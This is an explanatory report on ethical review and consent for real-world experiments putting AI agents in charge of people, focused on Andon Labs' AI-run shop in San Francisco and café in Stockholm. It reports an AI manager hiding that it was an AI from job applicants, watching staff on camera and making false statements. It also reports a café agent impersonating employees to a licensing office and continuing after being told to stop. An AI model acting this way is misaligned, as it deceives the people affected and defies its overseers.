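# Public experiments that put AI in roles normally held by people: ethical review, consent and oversight before deployment

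## What counts as an experiment on people, and which ones must be reviewed

Companies, universities and governments now test AI systems in jobs that people normally hold, such as shop manager, job interviewer and prescriber. These tests involve real workers, applicants and patients, whose pay, prospects or health depend on what the system does. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long had to submit many studies on people to a committee before starting them. It is less clear whether a company has the same duty when it tests an AI as its staff's manager. Andon Labs, an AI startup, ran such a test at a shop in San Francisco, and *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that the AI dismissed a worker. Under US federal research rules, a company spending its own money usually needs nobody's approval for such a trial, for reasons that have little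 to do with how risky it is.

### The power of the role and the people under it

The harm an AI system can do in such a test depends heavily on the power that comes with its role. A manager can hire and dismiss people, a prescriber can supply or refuse a medicine, an interviewer judges applicants, and a moderator can remove other people's contributions. An AI manager here means a system that hires, schedules, instructs, disciplines or dismisses people, whoever legally employs them, since a company can sign the contracts while the software gives the orders. Job titles are a poor guide to a system's power. A system that drafts a rota for a person to approve has much less power over staff than one that issues the rota itself, and an AI interviewer may decide more than anyone intended if a busy recruiter barely checks its scores.

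The operator is the organisation that sets up and runs the experiment. A subject is a person over whom the AI holds power, such as an employee, an applicant or a patient. The AI has less power over customers, who are affected by its choices about stock or prices but can usually spend their money elsewhere. A bystander is someone who never joined the experiment but is affected by it, such as a supplier who has to sort out a mistaken order or an official who receives a faulty application.

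### The Belmont principles

American research ethics rests largely on *The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a national commission that Congress created in 1974. The commissioners, who included physicians, lawyers and ethicists, set out three ethical principles. Federal agencies must still follow these principles when they judge whether the research rules cover an activity.

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. In research it leads to informed consent, which is free agreement by a person who knows what will happen and can refuse or withdraw without penalty. The commissioners divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. On voluntariness, they warned that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people in authority, especially those who can impose sanctions. Employers have this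 kind of power over their staff.

Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and to achieve the best possible balance of benefit over harm. In practice, researchers meet this duty by systematically assessing risks and benefits before the study begins. The commissioners counted legal, social and economic harms alongside physical and psychological ones, so the assessment should cover lost wages as well as side effects.

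Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commissioners' American example was the Tuskegee syphilis study, which used disadvantaged rural Black men to observe the untreated disease and deprived them of effective treatment long after it became generally available. Investigators should therefore choose subjects for reasons connected with the problem under study, not because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

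The commission also had to decide which activities needed review, and it distinguished them by purpose. The Belmont Report defines practice as an intervention designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to generalizable knowledge, usually under a written protocol. A surgeon who departs from standard technique is not doing research for that reason alone, although the commissioners wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied at an early stage. Their general rule was that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed, even if it also involved practice.

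This distinction fits a clinic better than a shop. A company that installs an AI manager is rarely acting solely for the good of the staff, so the trial is usually not practice in the Belmont sense, and if the company only wants a cheaper manager, it may not be research either. In a footnote, the Belmont commissioners declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because they thought its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research. They left the subject to a successor body.

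### What the Common Rule treats as research

Federal agencies turn these principles into duties through the Common Rule. HHS's version is *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule defines research as "a systematic investigation" designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. Testing and evaluation can qualify, and so can parts of a demonstration or service programme, even if nobody calls the programme research.

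The word "generalizable" is hard to apply, and the most developed guidance on it concerns hospitals, which constantly change their routines and measure the results. In HHS's view, a group of hospitals that adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, and then counts the errors, is improving its own service. A project that introduces an untested intervention, partly to gather scientific evidence of how well it works, may well be research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has a firmer rule for its own projects. Under NIH's *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), a project is research if it randomly assigns participants to different groups or uses practices that are not standard. By that reasoning, a trial meant to find out how an untried kind of boss treats its staff looks like research, while a firm that installs proven scheduling software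 and checks whether lateness falls is not doing research.

An intention to publish does not determine whether a project is research. People publish accounts of ordinary improvements that are not research, and according to the HHS guidance, a project can be research even if nobody means to publish it. The boundary is unsettled enough for AI that HHS asked its advisory committee on research protections under what conditions collecting data to build or validate an AI system meets the definition of research.

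A study must also involve a "human subject", a term that is narrower in law than in everyday use. The Code of Federal Regulations defines it as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. An employee whose human manager is replaced by an AI, and whose conduct the operator then studies, fits that description well. But the experiment can also harm people who may not be subjects under this definition, such as a supplier who loses a morning to the AI's confusing emails but about whom the operator collects no information.

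### What an ethics committee does

Research covered by the Common Rule goes to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an IRB to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. They must include at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and at least one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may not help review it, except to answer the committee's questions.

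The committee can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. Before approving a study, it must find that the design keeps risks to subjects as low as possible and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. It also checks that investigators will select subjects equitably and will seek and document consent, unless the conditions for a waiver are met. Where appropriate, it looks for measures to protect subjects' privacy and a plan to monitor the data for their safety. Subjects vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, including economically disadvantaged people, need additional safeguards. The committee can later suspend or terminate an approved study that breaks its requirements or has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects.

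Many studies get a lighter review or none. Exempt categories include many surveys and "benign behavioral interventions". These interventions must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the adult subjects must agree to them beforehand. A trial in which an AI can dismiss people would be hard to fit into this category. One experienced member of the review board can alone review certain listed kinds of study if they pose no more than minimal risk, meaning the risk people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations.

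The Code of Federal Regulations directs even a full committee to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research, such as effects on public policy. A committee reviewing an AI manager would therefore weigh the chance that the system dismisses someone unfairly, but not the chance that a successful trial persuades other firms to replace their managers. The approval criteria also refer to risks to subjects. Risks to bystanders are addressed mainly after approval, through the duty to report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others".

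### Why most companies fall outside

The rule imposes these duties only on research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Universities and hospitals that take federal research money give the government a written assurance of compliance, and HHS has long let American institutions voluntarily extend that assurance to all their research, whoever pays for it. HHS revised the assurance form in March 2026, partly to clarify that the regulations apply to research it conducts or supports. A company using private money does not have to give an assurance. WCG, a firm that sells ethics reviews, tells clients that the rules do not apply to privately funded activities that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate, unless the organisation has chosen to apply them.

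The FDA exception is broad in medicine. The agency's separate definition of research, which Marshall University lists alongside the HHS one, covers any experiment that involves a human subject and a "test article", such as an unapproved drug or device. It applies even to privately funded experiments, so an AI that prescribes may raise legal questions that an AI that runs a shop does not.

A company can run an experiment on people and publish it in a scientific journal as research without being bound by the Common Rule. Facebook's study of moods remains the best-known example. For one week in January 2012, in an experiment on 689,003 users, the company hid some emotional posts from people's news feeds to see whether their own posts would change. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words they wrote fell very slightly, by about 0.1 percentage points. Two of the three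 authors were at Cornell University when the study ran, and the published paper credits all three with designing the research. Cornell's ethics committee nonetheless held that the project lay outside its programme, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. After an outcry, Inder Verma, editor of the journal that printed the paper, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook, as a private company, had been "under no obligation" to follow the Common Rule. He still called it a matter of concern that users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

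James Grimmelmann, a law professor, thought the partnership itself was the danger. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), he used the term "IRB laundering" for the practice in which a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one to escape both review and consent.

Other pressures can bring a study to a committee. Peer-reviewed journals typically require ethics review for publication, as *Exploring Ethics*, a 2025 paper on digital health companies, points out, but this requirement doesn't affect an operator that reports its results on its own website. University habit is a stronger pressure. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) had no federal funding but still obtained ethical approval for every site, eleven through a shared arrangement led by the University of Michigan and eight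 through their own committees. By contrast, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had no access to a board and went ahead without formal review, with informed consent from its 113 participants. The stakes were low, since the AI agent's actions were simulated and touched no real accounts.

An operator without its own review board can also pay a commercial board to review its experiment. Commercial boards' share of reviewed studies of investigational drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to government figures cited by Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy. Arnold Ventures also repeats a warning by government auditors that private equity investment, with its emphasis on speed and profit, may leave these boards less focused on harm to subjects.

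### Maryland, where the funding does not matter

The Common Rule sets a minimum and leaves in force any state, local or foreign law that gives people additional protection. The European Union, for example, has rules for testing certain AI systems in real-world conditions. In 2002, Maryland required "all research using a human subject" to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it. Counsel Stack's *Md. Code Ann., Health* reproduces that wording unchanged in its 2026 edition.

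In a letter on the bill, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained that the state law overrides the federal limit on whose research is covered but preserves the federal exemptions, so a harmless survey needs no more review in Maryland than elsewhere. Investigators should not decide for themselves that their work is exempt. Committees must show their minutes to anyone who asks, with confidential parts removed, and the Attorney General's summary says the office can go to court to prevent unlawful research.

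In 2014 Grimmelmann, then teaching in Maryland, wrote to the state's Attorney General, Doug Gansler, arguing that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had broken the statute. OkCupid had manipulated how it matched its users. CBS News reported in *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* that Gansler had promised to review the allegations. A Facebook spokesman told Witte (2014), of the Associated Press, that the company did not believe the law applied.

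One objection to Grimmelmann's reading also bears on any rule that would cover AI managers. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) pointed out that his reading would condemn practically every company doing research that involves people in Maryland, and mocked the idea that Facebook had trapped itself by using the word "research" in a letter. Businesses test things on people all the time. *The Upworthy Research Archive* alone holds 32,487 experiments that one media company ran to choose headlines and the like. No committee had to review them, and few people would want one to. But Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* draws its examples from cases where the experimenters have far more power over people, including trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. It contends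 that generative AI increasingly involves experiments on people, with no institution placed to prevent harm. A headline test and a trial of an AI manager can both be unreviewed experiments by a private company, but only the trial can lead to someone losing their job.

### Four questions for any such experiment

The law often leaves the operator to decide whether an experiment needs review, so it helps to have questions that apply whether or not a committee was involved. Four such questions come from the work a review committee would do.

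The reviewer of an experiment might be an ethics committee, a regulator, the community in which the AI will work, or a few of the operator's own employees. It matters whether the reviewers saw the plan before the experiment started, whether they could refuse it, and whether they had a stake in its going ahead.

Operators sometimes give people notice, which means telling them that an AI is in charge without asking for their agreement. Notice is easily confused with informed consent in documents. Any account of who consented also has to cover customers and bystanders, who aren't given the consent form for staff.

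An intervention threshold is an event or measured rate, fixed in advance, at which people step in, such as the first proposed dismissal or a set share of wrong prescriptions. Stepping in may mean human review, in which a person with the knowledge and power to change the outcome examines the AI's decision before or after it takes effect. Without a threshold, someone has to decide during the experiment when the results are bad enough to intervene, and that person is often the one who most wants the experiment to continue.

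A stopping rule is a threshold for suspending or ending a whole experiment. Under the Common Rule, the review committee can halt a study, and any subject can leave without penalty. In a privately run trial, only the operator may be able to halt the experiment, and employees may have to quit their jobs to leave it.

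## An AI that manages shop staff in San Francisco

Andon Market, the shop where an AI dismissed a worker in August 2026, is a privately run trial of this kind. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools and act over many steps). The shop's operator, Andon Labs, tests AI systems by having them run real businesses. Y Combinator, one of the startup's backers, lists a team of eight on its profile page, *Andon Labs*. The team designed the experiment, employed its subjects and could overrule the AI. Most of the public evidence about what happened also comes from them.

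### From vending machines to a shop

By August 2025, Andon Labs had agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) judged them not ready to manage a business alone. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) recounted that the agent at Anthropic had lost money and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and that reporters at The Wall Street Journal had quickly manipulated another agent.

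The company then wanted a harder test. In its launch post, quoted by Claw Times, it wrote of the newer models that "running vending machines is too easy for them now." According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. To buy a book or a candle, customers pick up a wired telephone and talk to Luna.

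Luna described its powers in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote about two weeks after the shop opened in reply to sceptics on an internet forum. It had access to the shop's bank account, purchasing and sales records, email, phone system, website, and hiring and scheduling. It could also watch the shop through the security cameras. When a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy, it asked "the Board", apparently the people at Andon Labs. Nobody approved most of its decisions in advance. Its examples from one week were orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with local artists, and changes to employees' schedules. The schedule changes went through with the same lack of review as the seafood orders, although a bad order costs the shop a little money and a changed schedule can deprive an employee of a day's pay or a free weekend.

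In the same post, Luna was asked whether it could fire people and answered, "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly." It then praised its two employees by first name. An experienced human manager would probably not discuss on a public website whether they could fire two identifiable people.

Some of Luna's early mistakes were harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare 999 on the shop floor, and it tried to hire a painter who turned out to be in Afghanistan. Others made work for staff and customers. SFist (2026) reported that Luna scheduled nobody for the opening day, and one of the new employees came in at the last minute. In June, two visitors from a hospital's psychiatry division came to the shop while Luna was offline. The employee there could not help them because nobody had authorised taking cash, cards or any other payment. The visitors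 spent about two weeks exchanging emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

### Hiring without saying who was hiring

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment site, and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes.

When Luna interviewed applicants, it sometimes told them that it was an AI only if they thought to ask directly. It explained that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because, as The Next Web quotes it, this would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". By its own account, then, Luna left this out because it might change applicants' decisions. Informed consent requires that kind of information, though a recruiter can reasonably leave many other details of a job until the interview.

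The omission also affected who became a subject. Some computer science students applied because they were curious about the shop, and Luna rejected them for lacking retail experience. That is an ordinary reason for a shop to reject someone but an odd one for an experiment, since these applicants knew what they were volunteering for and presumably needed the wages less. Andon Labs could have advertised for people willing to work under an AI manager. The applicants would have been fewer and less typical, but none would have first learned of the experiment during a job interview.

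A more serious allegation, reported by the business magazine Success, is that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. Other accounts of the shop do not confirm this, and with so few employees, a difference could reflect different duties. Still, the operator could easily have checked. Luna chose staff and negotiated their pay, and an employer that lets software set wages needs someone to compare them before the first payday.

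### The cameras and the phone rule

Luna used the shop's security cameras to supervise employees. According to Success, it reviewed footage that showed an employee checking a phone during a slow hour, and responded by adding a rule about phone use at work to the employee handbook.

Many human managers have made similar rules, and this one is mild. But an AI manager can watch staff with much less effort. A human owner with two shops and a family will look at very little footage, while an agent can examine images all day and has no strong reason to stop. The same system also wrote the rule, gathered the evidence and applied the rule to the employee, with no person in between. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the surveillance as a privacy concern and also lists false statements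 Luna made about the shop. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does not present the entries as its official views.

No harm to the employee is on record. But the company's public promises to staff did not limit what Luna could watch for or require a person to approve new rules.

### What Andon Labs promised the staff

The main safeguard is that Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs everyone at the shop, with what the company calls "guaranteed pay, fair wages, and full legal protections". According to SFist, Andon Labs told Business Insider that the shop was a controlled experiment and that it would step in when needed. Fortune (2026) noted that the company added "For now" in its launch post right after promising that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

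These promises are valuable. The staff still receive their wages if Luna wastes its whole budget, and they can complain to or sue a human employer if it gives an illegal order. Many workers who take instructions from scheduling software have no comparable assurance that anyone is watching it. But even with "full legal protections", the staff could still lose their jobs through an unwise decision that breaks no law, because employers in California, as in most of the United States, can generally dismiss people without giving a reason.

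The promise to step in was also vague. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the company would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, but the company has not listed the events that would require a person to act. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* adds that he described the oversight as a way to let the system show what it could do, not to steer it. This makes sense for an experiment, because constant correction would reveal more about the people correcting Luna than about Luna. But it also means that protecting staff conflicts with getting results, since each time Andon Labs steps in early to spare an employee some trouble, it loses a finding. A written threshold for intervention would have settled some of these cases before anyone had a result to protect.

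The company is unusually sceptical of human oversight. Its Y Combinator profile includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" and describes its work on AI control, the study of how to limit the damage an AI system can do even if it misbehaves. There is a decent argument for this view. People who approve hundreds of machine decisions soon stop reading them, and a company that relies on their approval may feel safer than it is. But at Andon Market, the company offered its staff human oversight as their safeguard, and it had not yet shown that anything else could replace it.

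### The case for doing it in public

Petersson told NBC News that the purpose was to "collect learnings so that we can build more ethical systems in the future", and that the company wanted to be open about the models' shortcomings. He expects AI to run whole companies one day and to employ people. If he is right, it is better for a small lab that guarantees wages to discover the problems at one shop than for a large retailer to discover them at a thousand. A simulation would have been safer, but Luna's weaknesses were exposed by problems that simulated employees do not cause, such as arriving late for months or buying snacks on the company card. Other operators can learn from failures only if someone publishes them, and Andon Labs has published many embarrassing ones.

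Barmann (2026) disputes this in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calling Andon Market a store with "no clear purpose" except to market the startup behind it, and admitting that his own article was helping. The shop can be both useful research and good publicity. But publicity gives the operator an interest in dramatic events, and the first dismissal of a human by an AI was the shop's most widely reported event.

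Even if an experiment needs real people, the company running it can tell applicants about it before they apply and have someone independent review the plan. Customers got better notice than applicants did. A sign in the shop read "First AI run store!!!", and Andon Market's website called it an "AI-owned boutique" and signed Luna's motto with the title "Owner", although the company held the lease.

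### The dismissal, step by step

Luna wrote the employee handbook six days before hiring. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026).

One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. If the first three late arrivals were unexcused and fell within 30 days, the handbook required a written warning by the ninth shift at the latest, because only six shifts started on time. Luna formally recorded only six late arrivals and let the rest pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder. On one day when the worker was alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. The worker had also bought personal snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. These details come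 from the employer's side, though a colleague also told Pirate Wires (2026) that the worker had been unreliable.

Luna did not enforce its own attendance policy because the policy was no longer in its working text. A language model works from the text in its current input, so an agent that runs for months has to store older material and search for it. The handbook was still in storage, but nothing prompted Luna to look there when the worker was late again. Andon Labs regards this as typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over months and acting without a prompt. The attendance rule set a precise threshold in advance, but it failed because Luna had to retrieve it before applying it and did not. A calendar reminder or a simple counter would have worked better.

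People at Andon Labs eventually intervened. They told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." The first instruction restored the missing guidelines. The second was less neutral, because a manager whose superiors ask whether an employee fits can usually guess which answer they would prefer. The company could instead have asked Luna to review the attendance record and propose a response.

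Even so, Luna at first proposed only a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and Ynetnews as formal. A researcher at the company then pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna compared this with the full record and advised the company to dismiss the worker, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and the general unreliability. It also offered a milder alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

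People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and decided to dismiss the worker. Luna had suggested giving the news in a conversation, which in practice meant that a human would give it, and a person did so. The company announced the dismissal on 14 August, and TIME reported it the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

Accounts differ on what warnings the worker had received. The Next Web describes months of progressive warnings and extra training. Pandey, in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, attributes a similar claim to Andon Labs, and Ynetnews mentions a formal warning. The Star instead describes a lenient manager that routinely forgave the lateness until people stepped in. The researcher's correction suggests that a written warning did exist, but if Luna had issued it, Luna had lost track of that too.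 People may have issued it instead, or "warning" may cover anything from a friendly message to a formal letter. This matters to the worker because a written warning makes clear that the job is at risk. Without one, someone whose manager has overlooked 11 late arrivals could reasonably think that nobody minds.

It is also unclear which model was running. The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and smaller model. Both could be right if Andon Labs switched models during the experiment. The AI manager would then have kept its name while the model behind it changed, and the earlier leniency and later severity might have come from different models.

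### Replaying the decision on other models

Andon Labs then gave the same scenario to seven models, three times each. Four of them recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models tended to do so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never recommended it, and Andon Labs did not explain why. After someone on social media guessed that the older GPT-4o would have kept the worker on, Andon Labs tested that model too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Critics had long accused GPT-4o of telling users what they wanted to hear, and that tendency might explain the result.

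Three runs per model are too few to estimate precisely how often each one recommends dismissal. A model that does so 80% of the time has about a 51% chance of doing so in all three runs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A model with a 20% rate, like GPT-4o, has the same chance of never doing so in three runs, so GPT-5.6 Terra may be no less likely than GPT-4o to recommend dismissal. The overall trend across models is more believable than the result for any one of them. If the replays included the human prompts, as a repeat of the same scenario probably would, they show what the models decide once someone has asked them, but not whether a stronger model would have noticed the lateness without help.

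There was no comparison shop with a human manager, so "controlled experiment" here seems to mean that the company kept control, not that it had a control group. Petersson said a human would have dismissed the worker much sooner. Many shop managers would probably agree, but this is his opinion.

The search for a replacement produced a similar pattern. One applicant's history had several worrying features, including frequent job changes, which the models treated as broad experience. They recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded them of the problems with the dismissed worker, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference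 check before any hire. This is a normal requirement, but the applicant had already worked a shift when it was introduced, and was rejected because Luna could not get a reference.

Luna was agreeable in other ways too. Between them, Luna at Andon Market and the agent that manages the company's café in Stockholm approved all 26 requests for leave and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The figures are combined, so they don't show which manager was more lenient. They are also hard to reconcile with the reports of escalating warnings, unless the company counted before those warnings began or people issued the warnings.

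Approving everything can also hurt staff. TechFeed reports that Luna once approved seven-day working weeks that may have broken California labour law. California can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day of work, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have been liable.

### Who decided?

Andon Labs called the dismissal "Luna's decision", but conceded that "we had to remind her to act". Most headlines reported only the first part. The replays offer some support for the company's description. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4o mostly declined to dismiss the worker, so Luna's recommendation depended on the choice of model and not only on the prompts.

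But people controlled most of the process that led to that recommendation. They decided when to raise the matter and how to phrase it. When Luna proposed a warning, they supplied information that made a warning look inadequate. That information may well have been correct, and a reviewer who spots a missing fact ought to mention it. Still, they could have kept the worker by accepting the warning or, later, the two-week improvement plan in Luna's final answer, and they did neither. It is more accurate to say that Andon Labs dismissed the worker on the advice of an AI that it had prompted twice.

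The human review was not independent. The company reviewing the decision had started the process, wanted to know whether an AI would go through with it, and had a milestone to announce if it did. Petersson said he did not consider the decision illegal or unethical, which was his stated test for stepping in. Yet the company had already stepped in because Luna was being too lenient, a reason outside that test. Staff who heard that people would step in when needed would probably have taken this as a promise to protect them from the AI, but in both the dismissal and the replacement hire, the people were stricter than the AI.

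None of this means the worker should have kept the job. Being late for 17 of 23 shifts would get someone dismissed from most shops, and the colleague Pirate Wires interviewed was not upset about it. He called working there "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews, however, reports that employees found working for an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting". With so few staff, both reports could be accurate.

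There is also a legal question of how much of a dismissal an AI has to perform before it counts as the AI's decision, and California's legislature has taken it up in a bill, SB 947. Andon Market shows how hard this would be for an outsider to judge. The firm's records would show that Luna recommended the dismissal and a person then approved it. Only the earlier prompts reveal that the person had started the process.

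### Review and consent

No outside ethical review of Andon Market is on public record. Neither the company's quoted statements nor the press accounts mention an ethics committee, a commercial review board or an independent monitor. The only outside check that Fortune describes is a Swedish labour inspection of the café. As a private company running a shop, Andon Labs probably had no obligation to seek review. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described the place as "part store and part social experiment", and the Belmont commissioners declined to make policy on social experimentation.

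A committee could have asked whether applicants would know before the interview that an AI would manage them, and whether Luna could discipline someone over something it saw on camera. It could also have asked which staff decisions needed a person's approval, and whether an employee could appeal to somebody who was not running the experiment. Andon Labs could have answered these questions without knowing how Luna would behave, perhaps in a few days.

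The staff agreed to work at the shop and, once there, knew who was in charge. The company's public assurances cover wages and legal rights but not consent to take part in research, or a way to leave the experiment and keep the pay. A consent form would not have solved the harder problem of whether employees can freely consent to an employer's experiment, though it would at least have told them that their mistakes might become data. The dismissed worker's attendance record has now been a test case for at least eight AI models and a news story in several countries. Press reports leave out the worker's name, which gives some protection, but colleagues at such a small shop could easily identify the person.

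Outside scrutiny came only afterwards, and much of it focused on money. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), another AI-generated database entry, classifies the episode as an AI incident because of the financial harm to the store, and its reasoning does not mention the employee's job loss.

### The shop in December 2026

Andon Market has not made a profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one. The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200 by August, according to Ynetnews. Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and poor business sense, though some of the money must have gone on fitting out and stocking the shop. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report from the news site SFGate that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

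The shop was still open when the public radio station KQED visited for a podcast, *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December. The producer spoke to Luna, and to the human employees about the effects of the dismissal. A photograph shows an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21 on the counter tablet. If that is the remaining balance, the original budget would soon run out at the same rate of spending, and the staff's pay would then depend on Andon Labs' willingness to keep funding the shop.

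The tablet also listed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2, newer than either of the models reported in August. In the company's replays, more capable models recommended dismissal more readily, so the staff at Andon Market may now have a stricter manager than the one that hired them. Petersson has warned that developers are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that if such systems can dismiss people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in." Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening its platform to others. A business that uses it could put an AI in charge of staff without making any of the promises that Andon Labs made to its own employees.

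## An AI-run café in Stockholm and the people who never agreed to take part

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, the same month as Andon Market, and put an AI called Mona in charge. Andon Labs employs the baristas, as it does the shop staff in San Francisco. The baristas had clearer warning than Luna's applicants. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the first line of Mona's job advertisement said that an AI was doing the hiring. To get bread, electricity and permits, Mona also dealt with suppliers, drivers and officials. These bystanders had not answered any advertisement, and nobody asked for their consent.

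### What reached people outside the café

The news agency AP reported in May that Andon Labs gave Mona only basic instructions. Mona was to run the café at a profit, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed. It arranged the electricity and internet, applied for permits, hired staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Mona, the AI running the café, ordered erratically. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, and the baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Those mistakes mostly hurt the café's own budget, but others made work for suppliers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on a post by the company, reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours.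 Simon Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company as admitting that after a mistake Mona often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY", asking to change or cancel the order.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that Mona probably lost track of old orders once they dropped out of its working text, much as Luna did with its attendance policy. In Stockholm, though, some of the resulting problems affected other firms. One emergency order arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on a day off. Nextgov/FCW describes a delivery, possibly the same one, that was booked for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. The driver had no key, door code or place to leave the boxes.

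Mona also applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It enclosed a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street, and the police sent the application back for revision. The police website did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to log in to official services and sign documents. Requiring it would in effect have made a person sign the application, giving Andon Labs at least a chance to check the sketch before the police saw it.

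The emails about an alcohol licence were worse. According to PYMNTS, Mona wrote to the licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to answer a human name faster. It was not getting round an identity check. After being told to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* also reports the repeated impersonation, but both articles rely on Andon Labs' own account, so they don't confirm each other. The company benefits from colourful stories, but it would be odd to invent one in which its agent deceives a regulator and then ignores an order to stop.

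### Willison's objection

Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about AI, enjoyed the anecdotes about eggs and tomatoes but objected to the treatment of the police and the suppliers. He did not think it ethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" who had never opted in. He proposed that operators keep a person involved in "outbound actions that affect other people", meaning anything the agent sends or does outside the experiment.

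Andon Labs set up the café partly to find out which mistakes an agent would make, and it knew from its vending machines and its shop that there would be some. Every new business wastes some of other people's time, but most owners try to avoid mistakes. The company had arranged for its own staff to be paid whatever Mona did, but it made no similar arrangement to protect a wholesaler's clerk or a permit officer.

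### What can be said for letting Mona write its own emails

Suppliers are paid and can refuse orders. The ten orders in 48 hours cost the café about $106 in wasted delivery fees. A supplier that finds Mona tiresome can charge for late changes, set a minimum order or close the account. Dealing with disorganised customers is part of a wholesaler's job, and its prices presumably cover some of that work.

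This is a reasonable reply, but it works less well for a cancelled order, which takes time to process and may bring in nothing. The prospect of future sales to the café is also a weak reason to put up with the trouble. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. A supplier also needs to know what it is dealing with before it can decide whether to continue. By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, apparently to compare how the two ran the café, and a barista noticed that Mona had become much fussier about stock. A wholesaler who had learned to work with the old Mona might have had to start again without knowing why.

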